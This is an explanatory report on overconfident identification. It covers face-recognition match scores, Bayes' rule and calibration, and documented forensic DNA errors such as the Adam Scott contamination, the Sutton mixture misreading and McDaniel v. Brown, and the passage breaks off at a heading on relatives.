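# Overconfident identification in autonomous systems: lessons from forensic DNA errors

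## What does it mean to identify someone, and what is overconfidence?

Identification is the conclusion that a trace, an image, a signal or an account belongs to one particular person or thing. A detective identifies someone from a fingerprint, and a phone identifies its owner's face before unlocking. Most mistakes do little harm. If the phone stays locked, the owner tries again. Mistakes by autonomous systems can be more serious because an action follows from the identification, and some actions cause harm that nobody can undo. This report considers three kinds of system: face recognition that police use for arrests, weapons that select their own targets, and software agents, which are AI programs that act on accounts and computers for a user.

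Forensic DNA testing has a long record of the same problem. Since the late 1980s, laboratories have compared DNA from crime scenes with DNA from suspects and reported how rare the shared pattern is, sometimes with figures of one in many millions. Some of those figures were reported for people who had nothing to do with the crime. The worry in both fields is overconfidence, meaning that the stated confidence is higher than the actual rate of correct identifications.

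### Sorting, checking and searching

Software monitoring a road through a camera might conclude that an object is a truck. This is classification, which puts a thing into a class and leaves open which member of the class it is. At a border post, software might compare a driver's face with her passport photo to check her claimed identity. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Police with a photo of an unknown driver might search millions of stored photos for a name, which is one-to-many matching. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) phrases the two tasks as questions: "Are you who you claim to be?" and "Is this person known to us?" Engineers often reserve the word "identification" for the search, but a check and a search both point to one particular person, so both count as identification in the broader sense.

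Sellers and agencies blur these distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that vendors sometimes market tools that only estimate traits such as age or sex as facial recognition, and that the US airport security agency calls its one-to-one check "facial comparison". By contrast, the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, separately defines assigning people to categories, verifying a person one-to-one, and establishing an identity by comparison with a database.

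The difference matters because a search has many more chances to go wrong. A check compares one face with one record. A search compares it with every record on file, and a rate of false matches that looks tiny for a single comparison adds up over thousands of them. (The sum is only a rough guide, since some search programs take shortcuts and don't compare the records one by one.)

Another, less obvious problem is that the right answer may not be in the database at all. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in a paper on how to score face recognition tests, treated the watch list as the general case. Software compares each face with a list of people, and it can miss someone who is on the list or flag someone who isn't. Verification is then a watch list with one name. In a "closed-set" test, every face belongs to someone on the list, so even good results don't show how often the system would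 flag a stranger.

The leading facial recognition algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches through 12 million mugshots, according to the National Academies. But the photos were mostly close to ideal, and the figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. The main source of false matches, according to the same report, is searches for people who are not in the database. Most visitors to a casino, for example, are not on its list of card sharps. The risk is greater in police searches because investigators usually set no minimum similarity score, so the program returns the most similar candidates whether or not the person is on file.

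### What a match score is

A face recognition program turns each photo into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and produces a match score, a single number for how similar they are.

A match score is not a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one, especially when it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Each developer picks a scale, and the National Academies list some that don't resemble probabilities, such as 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3. Developers also distribute scores differently on the same scale. Some make nearly all true pairs score at the top and nearly all false pairs at the bottom, so a 0.95 from one product can mean something quite different from a 0.95 from another. No standard governs the scale or the distribution of scores. A low score is also ambiguous, because the photos may show different people or one of them may be out of focus.

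To turn scores into decisions, an operator picks a threshold and treats every pair that scores above it as a match. A tester can then run the system on many pairs of photos that show different people and count how often it reports a match. That rate estimates the false positive probability, the chance that the system reports a match between two samples that do not match.

This number is useful, but it is the chance that an innocent person will be flagged. An officer deciding whether to arrest someone who has been flagged needs the chance that the person is innocent. *The Interpretation of DNA Evidence* (Kaye, 2016), a teaching text on probability in the courtroom, uses a die to show how much two such probabilities can differ. If a roll came up one, the number is certain to be odd, but if we know only that the number was odd, the chance that it was a one is a third.

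### Bayes' rule and a wanted person in a crowd

Bayes' rule gets from one kind of number to the other. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false; a probability of one in six is odds of 1 to 5. The prior odds are the odds that an identification is right before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the identification is right than if it is wrong. The rule is a multiplication:

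posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In symbols, with $H$ for the hypothesis that the identification is right and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose one wanted person is among 10,000 passers-by in a railway station. A camera system always flags the wanted person and flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. How likely is a flagged person to be the wanted one?

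The system flags the wanted person and about ten of the 9,999 others. The police then have about eleven people to stop, ten of whom are innocent, so a flag is right about 9 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that a given passer-by is the wanted person are 1 to 9,999. The system is certain to flag the wanted person and flags anyone else with probability 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 9,999, which is roughly 1 to 10, or one chance in eleven. The flag is strong evidence, but the initial odds were so low that the flagged person is still probably not the wanted one.

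The chance that a flag is right depends on the crowd as well as the camera. If the wanted person is in a crowd of 100, the system flags an innocent person in only about one in ten scans, and a flag is right about 91 percent of the time. In a crowd of a million, the same system flags a thousand innocent people, and a flag is right about once in a thousand. If the wanted person is not in the crowd, every flag is wrong.

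The example is more favorable than real life in two ways. Real systems sometimes miss the person they are looking for, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Also, "1 in 1,000" is an average, and some people are more likely than others to be falsely matched. The National Academies describe a test in which algorithms used a photo of a woman to search a database containing one photo of her sister and 12 million photos of unrelated people. Every algorithm tested picked the sister as the closest match. A cut-off could have excluded her, because her score was lower than a true match's would be, but identical twins almost always produce high-scoring false matches.

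Establishing the prior odds is harder. The station example supplies them, but in practice the police seldom know whether the wanted person is in the crowd at all. Some statisticians also object to assigning a probability to a hypothesis about a single case, a dispute that Kaye acknowledges. These problems don't remove the need for a prior, because anyone who infers "this person is probably guilty" directly from "the system rarely flags innocent people" has assumed one without examining it.

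### Calibration and overconfidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the identifications it makes with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten should be correct. If only six in ten are, the system is overconfident by 30 percentage points at that level.

Suppose the maker of the station camera advertises it as 99.9 percent accurate. This is true in the sense that the system gives the right result for about 9,990 of the 10,000 passers-by, because it correctly ignores nearly everyone. But if the screen shows "99.9 percent" beside each flagged face, and an officer reads this as the chance that the flagged person is the wanted one, the stated confidence is about 90 points too high. If the screen showed "9 percent" instead, the same flags would be calibrated, and an officer could sensibly treat them as a reason to ask for identity papers. Overconfidence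 is therefore a fault in the confidence attached to a result, and a system can be overconfident while making few errors overall.

Calibration can only be measured over many identifications. One wrong identification made with 90 percent confidence doesn't show that a system is overconfident, since one in ten should be wrong at that level. Calibration alone also doesn't make a system useful. If a wanted person is among 10,000 passers-by, a program that gave each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that person would be perfectly calibrated but would never find the person.

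### DNA profiles

A DNA profile is a short list of numbers that a laboratory reads from a handful of places in a person's DNA. At each place, called a locus, a short sequence of chemical letters repeats, and the number of repeats varies a great deal from person to person. Everyone inherits one count from each parent, so each locus yields a pair of numbers, such as 14 and 15. The British standard in 2012 used ten loci plus a test for sex. Since a profile leaves out nearly all of a person's DNA, two people can share one. *Assessing the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, a guide for British courts by Puch-Solis, Roberts and colleagues, argues that profiling will never produce a verifiably unique match. A laboratory can instead report the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person, picked at random, has the same profile as the sample. Analysts estimate it by counting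 how common each variant is in samples of the population and combining the frequencies across loci.

In the simplest case, with a clean sample and no relatives or laboratory mistakes, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the random match probability. A match on a profile that one person in a million shares therefore multiplies the prior odds that the suspect is the source by a million. A Nevada trial left out the prior odds. Prosecutors charged Troy Brown with rape in 1994, and the laboratory reported that fewer than one person in 3 million would share the matching profile. Under questioning, the analyst converted that figure to 99.999967 percent and subtracted it from 100, which left 0.000033 percent. She then agreed that this was the chance that the semen was not Brown's. She had said more than once that she preferred "one in 3 million", and she was right to, because the percentage presented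 a random match probability as the chance of having the wrong man, without using any prior odds.

Brown may still have been the right man. He lived in the same trailer park as the victim, so the prior odds were much higher than for a stranger, and the US Supreme Court held that the match and the other evidence supported the conviction. Kaye considers it debatable how much the mistake mattered. An identification can be correct even when the number attached to it is unjustified, which is one reason such numbers can go unchallenged for years.

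DNA makes a good test case because its statistics are the best founded of any forensic identification method, yet laboratories have still reported matches to people who had no part in the crime. Critics attacked those statistics fiercely in the early 1990s, but in 1996 a second committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found the usual way of estimating profile frequencies generally sound. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, calls DNA typing "a relatively mature and well-studied forensic technology", though he warns against lumping all its forms together. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers reviewed seven kinds of forensic comparison, including bitemarks, footwear and hair. It found only fingerprints and DNA from one person or a simple mixture foundationally valid, according to a summary by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys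 general. Face recognition has nothing like the population data behind a random match probability, and its match scores don't share a scale.

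## How have DNA tests pointed to the wrong person?

When DNA evidence first reached the courts, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, some experts testified that a false match was impossible because a test would give either the right result or no result. Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, traces this claim through advertisements, testimony and appeal rulings. If pressed, the experts conceded that people could make mistakes, but they counted those mistakes separately from errors of the test itself, even though a false match can put an innocent person in jail whatever its cause. Jonathan Koehler, who studies laboratory error, called this distinction "a sinister semantic game".

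The documented errors have a few recurring causes. DNA from one sample contaminates another, someone switches two samples, an analyst misreads a mixture of several people's DNA, or two people happen to share all the markers the laboratory tested. Even without a laboratory mistake, a test can point to the wrong person if their DNA reached the crime scene innocently.

### Contamination

In October 2011 police in Manchester, England, charged Adam Scott with rape based only on a DNA match. LGC Forensics, the company that ran the test, put the chance of such a match with someone unrelated to Scott at about one in a billion. Scott spent four and a half months in custody for a crime he had nothing to do with. Andrew Rennison, then Britain's Forensic Science Regulator, investigated the error, and his *Report into the circumstances of a complaint* (Rennison, 2012) reconstructs it almost hour by hour.

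The company had Scott's saliva because of an unrelated spitting incident in Exeter. On October 6 a robot extracted DNA from the saliva in one cell of a disposable plastic tray. The robot dropped used trays into a box that looked the same as the boxes of new ones, and at some point a technician loaded a stack of used trays back into the machine. A few days later the robot processed a swab from the Manchester victim in the same cell, which still held traces of Scott's saliva.

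The laboratory missed several warnings. Five of the six swabs from the victim showed only her boyfriend's DNA, and the sixth showed his DNA plus 17 of the 20 numbers in Scott's profile. With each batch, laboratories run a blank sample that should contain no DNA, but this batch's blank gave a strong profile. A colleague told the scientist in charge that the likely cause was a single contaminated tube or pipette, and she carried on. On October 11 staff noticed that someone had reused trays in another batch. They changed the procedure but didn't check thoroughly for earlier incidents.

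Scott told the police that he hadn't been in Manchester. Prosecutors asked for phone records, hoping to show that he had. In December, the records showed that his phone had been in Plymouth, on the south coast, a few hours after the rape. The detective on the case began to doubt the match and pressed for more tests. The laboratory didn't run one until February 27, and the result matched Scott again because the analysts had reused the same contaminated extract. They then started again from the swabs and found none of his DNA. Prosecutors dropped the case on March 7, 2012.

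The one-in-a-billion figure was calculated correctly, and the DNA in the extract really was Scott's. The laboratory was wrong about where the DNA came from. Rennison thought the case would probably have collapsed before trial for lack of other evidence. A check of about 26,000 samples that had gone through the same process found no further contamination.

Other contaminated matches came to light because the results were implausible. A Washington State Patrol laboratory reopened an old rape case and got a database match to a young offender who would have been a toddler at the time. Staff had been using his sample for training, and it had contaminated the evidence. In Germany, police spent years looking for the "Phantom of Heilbronn", a woman whose DNA was repeatedly found at the scenes of crimes ranging from theft to murder, and offered a reward of 300,000 euros. Thompson recounts that the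 DNA came from a woman who worked for the maker of the cotton swabs that police used to collect samples.

A mistaken match is much harder to recognize when it is plausible. A Michigan jury convicted Gary Leiterman in 2005 of murdering a law student almost four decades earlier, after his DNA matched evidence from her stockings. DNA from a drop of blood on her hand matched another man, who was four years old when she died. The laboratory had been handling samples from both men, for unrelated cases, at about the same time as the murder evidence. A defense expert, Dan Krane, considered contamination the most likely explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *The danger of DNA*, the prosecutor argued that the child might have been at the scene with a nosebleed, and pointed to Leiterman's handwriting and a gun he had owned. If the blood had matched a man of the right age, there might have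 been no dispute about contamination.

### Switched samples

In November 2001 a masked man with a baseball bat robbed a woman in her Las Vegas home and forced her to drive to a cash machine. Police stopped two cousins on bicycles nearby, Dwayne Jackson, 18, and Howard Grissom, 15, and found a blue hooded sweatshirt like the robber's in a car. Both denied the robbery and gave DNA samples. A technician put each cousin's DNA in the other's vial, so Grissom's DNA on the sweatshirt appeared to be Jackson's.

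Jackson told his lawyer that he was innocent, but he faced a DNA match and a possible life sentence, and he took a plea deal. He spent 1,112 days in jail or prison, for which the police later paid him $1.5 million, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Committee OKs $1.5 million settlement for wrongly imprisoned man*.

The police could have found the mistake in 2008, when Grissom went to prison for another robbery and the prison sent his DNA to the same laboratory. But the laboratory then compared Nevada prisoners only with evidence from open cases, and Jackson's guilty plea had closed this one. According to the Review-Journal's *Las Vegas police reveal DNA error put wrong man in prison*, within three months of Grissom's release, police in California arrested him for kidnapping, raping and stabbing a woman. California put his profile in the national database, which covers solved cases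 too, and in late 2010 his profile matched DNA from the sweatshirt. When the sheriff announced the error, he drew the distinction that Koehler had mocked, calling the mistake "not a scientific error or a technical error, but a human error". The Las Vegas Sun printed his statement in *Metro reviewing DNA cases after error led to wrongful conviction* (2011).

In 2000, a switch of reference samples at Philadelphia's city laboratory produced three false matches. The laboratory reported that Joseph McNeil's DNA was in three separate samples from a rape victim. McNeil denied the crime and turned down a favorable plea deal, but even his own lawyer couldn't believe that a DNA test would be wrong three times. An independent expert then noticed discrepancies in the report, and the lawyer asked for a fresh test of McNeil's DNA. The laboratory then realized that it had mixed up the reference samples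 from McNeil and the victim, and that the profile it had attributed to McNeil was the victim's own. All three matches depended on the same mislabeled reference, so they didn't independently confirm one another.

Switched samples can also clear a guilty person. London police had an early suspect for the "Night Stalker", a man believed to have committed more than 140 sexual assaults, but they wrongly ruled him out because reference samples had been switched, and the attacks continued for months.

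### Misread mixtures

Evidence from a crime scene often contains DNA from more than one person. The sample can show more than two numbers at a locus, and the analyst must work out which belong together. If a locus shows 15, 16 and 17, a contributor could have any of six pairs: 15 and 16, 15 and 17, 16 and 17, or one of the numbers twice. Many more people therefore fit a mixture than a single person's profile. In one of Thompson's examples, about 1 white American in 250 billion would share a full profile, but 1 in 790,000 would fit a mixture that includes it. Faint samples are even harder to interpret, because some of a contributor's numbers may be missing and stray ones may appear.

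Josiah Sutton went to prison because of this difference. In October 1998 two men abducted and raped a woman in Houston. She described both as about 5 feet 7 inches tall and 130 pounds. Sutton, who was 16, was roughly six inches taller and 60 pounds heavier. Five days after the attack, she sat in her car in a police parking lot and identified him and another teenager as the men. At Sutton's trial, an analyst from the police laboratory testified that 1 in 694,000 Black people would have the markers that linked him to the evidence. The jury convicted him in less than two hours, according to CBS News, and he received a 25-year sentence.

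The analyst had calculated how rare Sutton's own profile was, but the jury needed to know what share of men would fit the mixture. Thompson, who reviewed the file in 2003, put that share at about 1 in 15, so the laboratory had overstated the rarity by a factor of about 46,000. The police had also tested two suspects, and the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen Black men in Texas would fit was better than 1 in 8 (1 − (14/15)² ≈ 0.13). The laboratory had also reported that Sutton's DNA was consistent with semen from the back seat of the victim's car, although its own results ruled him out.

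Nobody in the courtroom caught the error. The Innocence Project's *Josiah Sutton* reports that his lawyer sent samples to an independent laboratory but never authorized the test. The error came out because a television station was investigating the Houston laboratory and Sutton's mother called the reporters after seeing the broadcast. A retest excluded him, and he left prison in March 2003 after four and a half years. In 2006 the national DNA database matched the evidence to another man, who pleaded guilty.

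In 1993, a jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping an 11-year-old girl in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in May 1991, and recommended prison terms totaling 3,220 years. According to laboratory testimony, semen on the girl's swimsuit had a genetic marker that Durham shared with at least 1 man in 10. Eleven witnesses put him at a shooting competition in Dallas at the time, and he had signed for purchases there. The prosecution argued that he could have committed the rape and then driven the 260 miles to Dallas.

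The laboratory had not fully separated the man's DNA from the girl's, and the combination looked like a match for Durham. Even so, a match that fits one man in ten is weak evidence to set against eleven witnesses. The Innocence Project arranged a new test in 1996, and its account, *Timothy Durham*, reports that four of the five markers excluded him. The DNA alone can't explain the verdict, because the girl had identified him and a police analyst had testified that his hair was very similar to hairs from the scene.

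These mistakes may have come from poor laboratories, as Houston's certainly was, but competent analysts can also disagree about the same DNA data. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from a Georgia gang rape for which Kerry Robinson was in prison. One of the rapists had named Robinson as part of a plea deal, and state law required other evidence to back up an accomplice's word. The state's analysts provided that evidence when they concluded that they could not exclude Robinson from the DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory and told them nothing else about the case. Twelve excluded Robinson, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

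The 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so the result is good evidence that trained people disagree about a difficult mixture. It is weaker evidence that knowledge of the case biased the original analysts, who may have differed from the 17 in other ways. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that firm conclusions are hard to draw from real casework. But there are other reasons to suspect bias. Thompson once asked an analyst why she had disregarded a discrepancy between two profiles. She answered that she knew the match was good because the police had found the victim's purse in the defendant's apartment.

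Robinson stayed in prison for more than eight years after the study came out. At his trial in 2002, the state's analyst repeatedly called his DNA a "match", though the analyst admitted under cross-examination that 500 to 1,000 other people in the area could have matched as well. A television station later tested four of its own staff, and all four had at least as much in common with the mixture as Robinson did. The closest was a 22-year-old white woman. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, analysis with newer software showed that a random African American was 1,800 times more likely than Robinson to have contributed to the mixture. A judge threw out Robinson's conviction in January 2020, and in 2023 prosecutors dropped the charges against his co-defendant, Sedrick Moore, who had been sentenced to 50 years.

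A larger survey, run in 2013 by NIST, the US standards agency, supports the same conclusion. Analysts from 108 laboratories examined a three-person mixture and the profile of a suspect who had not contributed to it. Seventy percent said he might be in the mixture, 24 percent called the data inconclusive, and 6 percent correctly excluded him, according to a news article quoted by CSIDDS (2015), a forensic science blog. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the Robinson study, because the organizers knew the right answer.

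Many laboratories now use software that weighs the possible combinations and reports a likelihood ratio. The software helps most when the sample is good. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, users of STRmix analyzed the same two samples. For the stronger sample, their ratios differed by no more than a factor of ten. For the fainter one, five participants excluded the person or called the comparison inconclusive, while others reported ratios from 20,000 to 8 million supporting the person's presence. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, a study of 83 human groups, found that false inclusions were more common for groups with less genetic diversity. For 36 of the groups, the rate was 1 in 100,000 or higher, even in three-person mixtures with two known contributors. That rate is low when testing a single suspect, but a search of a large database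 could still produce false matches.

### Coincidence and innocent transfer

In 1999 a DNA profile from a burglary in Bolton, in northern England, matched the database entry of Raymond Easton, who lived in Swindon, in the south. The profiles agreed at all six loci tested, and the stated odds of a chance match were 1 in 37 million. The police arrested Easton even though he was disabled and apparently couldn't have carried out the burglary. His disability raised doubts, and a test of more loci excluded him.

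In this case the laboratory had typed both samples correctly. The statistician David Balding pointed out that Britain had about 60 million people, so a profile shared by 1 in 37 million should belong to about two of them. If one is in the database and the other is the burglar, a search will find the wrong man.

More loci make this much less likely. For complete profiles of thirteen loci, the statistician Bruce Weir estimated the average chance that two unrelated people match at 1 in 200 trillion or less. But crime scenes often yield only part of a profile. Between 2001 and 2006, more than a quarter of the matches from searches of Britain's database pointed to more than one person, largely because of partial profiles. In Ohio, a six-locus partial profile from a burglar's hair, with odds of 1 in 1.6 million, matched Steven Myers ten years after the crime. The victim had described the burglar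 as short, stout and balding, but Myers was tall and skinny and would have been 15 at the time. He spent seven months in jail before a test of more loci cleared him.

Innocent transfer is a different problem, because the DNA on the evidence does belong to the person who matches. People leave DNA on cigarettes, glasses and clothing, and someone else can carry those objects to a crime scene. Investigators can bring in DNA too. The Netherlands Forensic Institute keeps about 3,000 profiles of outside crime-scene workers to recognize their DNA in samples. Transfer can also be deliberate. An accused serial rapist in Milwaukee reportedly smuggled his semen out of jail and had accomplices plant it on a woman who then claimed she had been raped. He hoped to convince the authorities that another man with the same DNA profile had committed his crimes. Better laboratory procedures would not catch such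 errors, because the test result is correct.

### How common are these errors?

The same Dutch institute has published unusually detailed records of its errors. From 2008 to 2012 it carried out 472,127 DNA analyses and logged 2,190 quality problems. Most never affected a conclusion, but 21 wrong results reached the authorities. *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors* (Kloosterman, 2014) lists three false matches, fourteen cases in which the institute wrongly reported no match, and four with both errors. In thirteen of the 21 cases, the laboratory obtained a correct result, but someone then evaluated or reported it wrongly.

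Seven reports with a false match in 472,127 analyses comes to about 1 in 67,000. This is not the risk in a given case, because one case can involve many analyses (Scott's had six swabs from the victim) and the count covers only the errors that somebody found. Kloosterman expects a significant number of wrong conclusions to stay undetected. Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak argue in *Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis* (2014) that a court needs the probability of an undetected error in the case before it. Koehler estimated a far higher rate of false matches, about 1 in 1,000, including those that the laboratory catches itself. Other experts told the Los Angeles Times that errors are rare and that proper precautions will catch them.

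Counts of wrongful convictions can't give the error rate of DNA testing either, because they include only cases that went wrong. For the National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), John Morgan reviewed 732 cases that the National Registry of Exonerations had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. They included 64 DNA examinations. He found some error connected with the evidence in 64 percent of these, and a wrong identification or classification in 14 percent, compared with 73 percent for bitemarks. Many of the DNA errors came from early methods, and mixtures were the most common source of misinterpretation.

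An error rate can't be calculated from the known cases because nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. Most known errors were discovered by luck. A Chicago woman escaped prosecution after a false database match in 2004 because she had been in prison at the time of the burglary. Scott could show that his phone had been in Plymouth. An innocent person who lived near the scene and spent the evening alone would have had no such proof, and their conviction would look like a success for DNA testing.

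Laboratories' own logs have the same gap. Over five years, a laboratory in Santa Clara County, California, recorded 23 contaminated samples, three switches and four errors in results or statistics, in about 3,100 cases. It caught these itself, which can fairly count in its favor, but Thompson argues that some errors are easier to see than others. A suspect's DNA in a blank sample is an obvious mistake, but if it gets into the evidence, it looks like a sign of guilt. Staff may also hide errors, so an empty log isn't reassuring. Managers at San Francisco's police laboratory told their accrediting body that no sample switch had happened, but its inspectors found that staff had falsified records to hide one. Routine proficiency tests add little, because analysts usually know they are being tested.

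Despite these errors, Thompson writes that DNA tests "undoubtedly incriminate the correct person in the great majority of cases". In *Test Applied to DNA Isn't Always A-OK*, he told the Los Angeles Times that he objects only to "bad DNA evidence". He saw ambiguous results, sloppy work or overstated findings in about a quarter of the cases he examined, though a specialist in such errors presumably sees them more often than they occur overall. DNA testing has also freed many people who were imprisoned on other evidence. It corrected most of the errors described here, and in the Las Vegas and Houston cases it identified the right man.

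But a second test doesn't always help. Retesting cleared Sutton and Durham because the evidence was sound and the first laboratory had misread it. In Scott's case, retesting failed at first because the analysts reused a contaminated extract. If the swab itself had been contaminated, a new extract from it would have failed too. Repeating the original six-locus test would have matched Easton again. In Robinson's case, a second test was impossible because the state of Georgia had destroyed the evidence by the time he asked for new DNA testing in 2005. His supporters could only reinterpret the old data.

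## What does a one-in-a-billion match probability leave out?

The one-in-a-billion figure in Adam Scott's case was a fair estimate of how rare his profile is. It did not include the false positive probability, which is the chance that the laboratory would report a match by mistake. The laboratory made that mistake in Scott's case.

American courts have cared far more about rarity than about error. As of 2003, many refused to admit a DNA match without a random match probability, but none had excluded a match because its false positive probability was unknown. In *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, Koehler counted at least 76 rarity estimates that one prosecution witness gave in an afternoon of O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial. They ranged from 1 in 1, for a characteristic that everyone shares, to 1 in a trillion.

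### Adding the laboratory to the likelihood ratio

Koehler argues that the evidence in such a case is the laboratory's report of a match, not the match itself. Jurors already treat eyewitness testimony this way. If a witness says that the defendant held the gun, jurors ask how well the witness could see and whether he has a reason to lie.

A formula can include both the rarity of the profile and the chance of a false report. Probably?'s *False positives*, a post on a statistics blog, credits it to a 2003 paper by Colin Aitken, Franco Taroni and William Thompson. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the suspect is the source of the sample, and let $R$ be the laboratory's report of a match. The likelihood ratio is then

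$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The numerator of the ratio is the probability that the laboratory reports a match if the suspect is the source. In that case the two profiles do match, and a competent laboratory with a decent sample should report it, so the formula sets this probability to 1. Laboratories sometimes miss a true match, but replacing 1 with 0.95 would lower the ratio by only 5 percent.

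The bottom is the probability of a reported match when someone else is the source. This can happen by coincidence: the other person has the same profile as the suspect, with probability RMP (the random match probability), and the laboratory correctly reports that the profiles match. Otherwise the profiles differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake, with probability FPP (the false positive probability). Only one of these can be true in a given case, so the probabilities add up:

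$$P(R \mid \text{not } H) = RMP + FPP \times (1 - RMP)$$

and therefore

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{RMP + FPP \times (1 - RMP)}$$

Suppose the random match probability is one in a billion and the false positive probability is 1 in 1,000. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then 0.001000001, so the ratio is about 1,000 rather than a billion. If the laboratory tests more loci and reduces the random match probability to one in a trillion, the ratio is still about 1,000. If it halves its error rate instead, the ratio doubles. Once the random match probability is far smaller than the false positive probability, the error rate effectively determines the ratio, and a rarer profile cannot raise it above 1 divided by the false positive probability. Rarity matters when the two probabilities are similar. If both are 1 in 1,000, the ratio is about 500.

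In real laboratories, the error rate is almost certainly larger than the match probability. Koehler lists estimates from the early 1990s that range from about 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 25. Laboratories have changed their methods since then, but even the Dutch institute's rate of about 1 in 67,000 would cap the ratio at about 67,000 if we took it as the false positive probability.

### What this does to a cold hit

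In a cold hit, the police had no suspect until a database search produced one. There may be little other evidence, so the prior odds that the suspect is the source are low. The table gives the posterior odds when the random match probability is one in a billion. It compares a cold hit (prior odds of 1:1000), a suspect the police picked out from many people in the area (1:100), and a suspect against whom they already had a fairly strong case (2:1).

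| False positive probability | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds 2:1 | Prior odds 1:100 | Prior odds 1:1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 2 billion to 1 | 10 million to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | even |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 200 to 1 | even | 1 to 10 |

In the last column, the same laboratory report can make it nearly certain that the suspect is the source, about as likely as not, or unlikely, depending on an error rate that the jury normally doesn't hear. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 cuts the odds from a million to one to just ten to one. Changing the random match probability from one in a billion to one in a million would hardly affect the lower three rows.

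With prior odds of 2 to 1, a match from even the worst laboratory in the table gives posterior odds of 200 to 1. Laboratory error is therefore most dangerous when DNA is nearly all the evidence, as it was in Scott's case.

### Two fallacies

The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the random match probability as the chance that someone other than the suspect is the source. In a pretrial hearing in the Simpson case, a police expert testified that about 1 person in 200 had the blood characteristics found in a trail of drops leading away from the murder scene, and that Simpson was one of them. (This was an older kind of blood test, but the logic is the same.) The expert agreed that about 40,000 people in Los Angeles County shared those characteristics. The match alone therefore didn't make it 99.5 percent likely that the blood was Simpson's because, as Koehler points out, 40,000 people can't each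 have a 99.5 percent chance of being the source of the same blood. Simpson was a far likelier source than most of them, but the reasons for thinking so came from outside the blood test.

The false positive fallacy is the same mistake applied to the laboratory's error rate. Someone hears that the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 percent of comparisons between samples that differ, and concludes that a reported match is 99 percent certain to be real. Suppose the police test 501 men in a town, one of whom left the sample. The laboratory correctly matches him and wrongly matches about five of the other 500. Only about one in six reported matches is real, for the same reason that most of the station camera's flags were wrong.

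Both fallacies leave out the prior odds, and a prosecutor could easily commit both in one sentence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, presented a hypothetical criminal trial to 541 people recruited online. Participants often misread the expert's numbers, including by committing the prosecutor's fallacy, and these misreadings were associated with their verdicts. However, they gave the DNA evidence about the right weight, given their own estimates of the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up. People can apparently take error into account, but in this experiment they had to estimate the error rate themselves.

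### McDaniel v. Brown

In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court described the prosecutor's fallacy in the case of Troy Brown, a Nevada man whose chance of innocence the prosecution had put at 0.000033 percent. The Court also warned against assuming that a person who is the source of the DNA is therefore guilty.

The possibility that someone's DNA was at a scene when the person never was can matter more than the possibility of a coincidental match. In the Simpson trial, the defense suggested that the police had planted some of the blood. Koehler notes that if a juror thought there was a 20 percent chance of this, the likelihood ratio for Simpson's having been at the scene could not exceed 5, even with a random match probability of one in many billions. This is because the blood would match him at least 20 percent of the time even if he had never been there.

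Two lower federal courts had ruled for Brown, relying on a report that the biologist Laurence Mueller wrote more than 11 years after the trial. They held that without the misleading testimony, no reasonable jury could have convicted him. The US Supreme Court reversed them because a court reviewing whether a jury had enough evidence must consider everything the jury heard, including evidence the judge should have kept out. Mueller also hadn't disputed that the DNA matched. Brown then argued that the testimony had made his trial unfair, but he raised this too late, so the justices didn't decide it. They therefore condemned the fallacy without establishing what a court must do when an expert commits it.

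Kaye uses Bayes' rule to show that the effect of the mistake depends on the other evidence. If that evidence made Brown as likely as not to be the source, a likelihood ratio of 3 million gives posterior odds of 3 million to 1, and the prosecutor's 0.000033 percent happens to be correct. With prior odds of 1:1000, the chance of having the wrong man would be about 0.03 percent, which is still small but a thousand times higher than the figure the jury heard. But if the police had found Brown by searching a database with 3 million other people in it, and had no other evidence against anyone in it, the odds that he was the source would be even.

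These calculations assume that the laboratory makes no errors. With a false positive probability of 1 in 1,000 and even prior odds, the chance of having the wrong man is about 0.1 percent, or 3,000 times what the prosecutor claimed. Nobody showed that the laboratory had made an error in Brown's case, and a second test arranged by his family also matched him. But the example suggests that the lower courts and the critics may have concentrated on an omission less important than laboratory error.

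### Relatives

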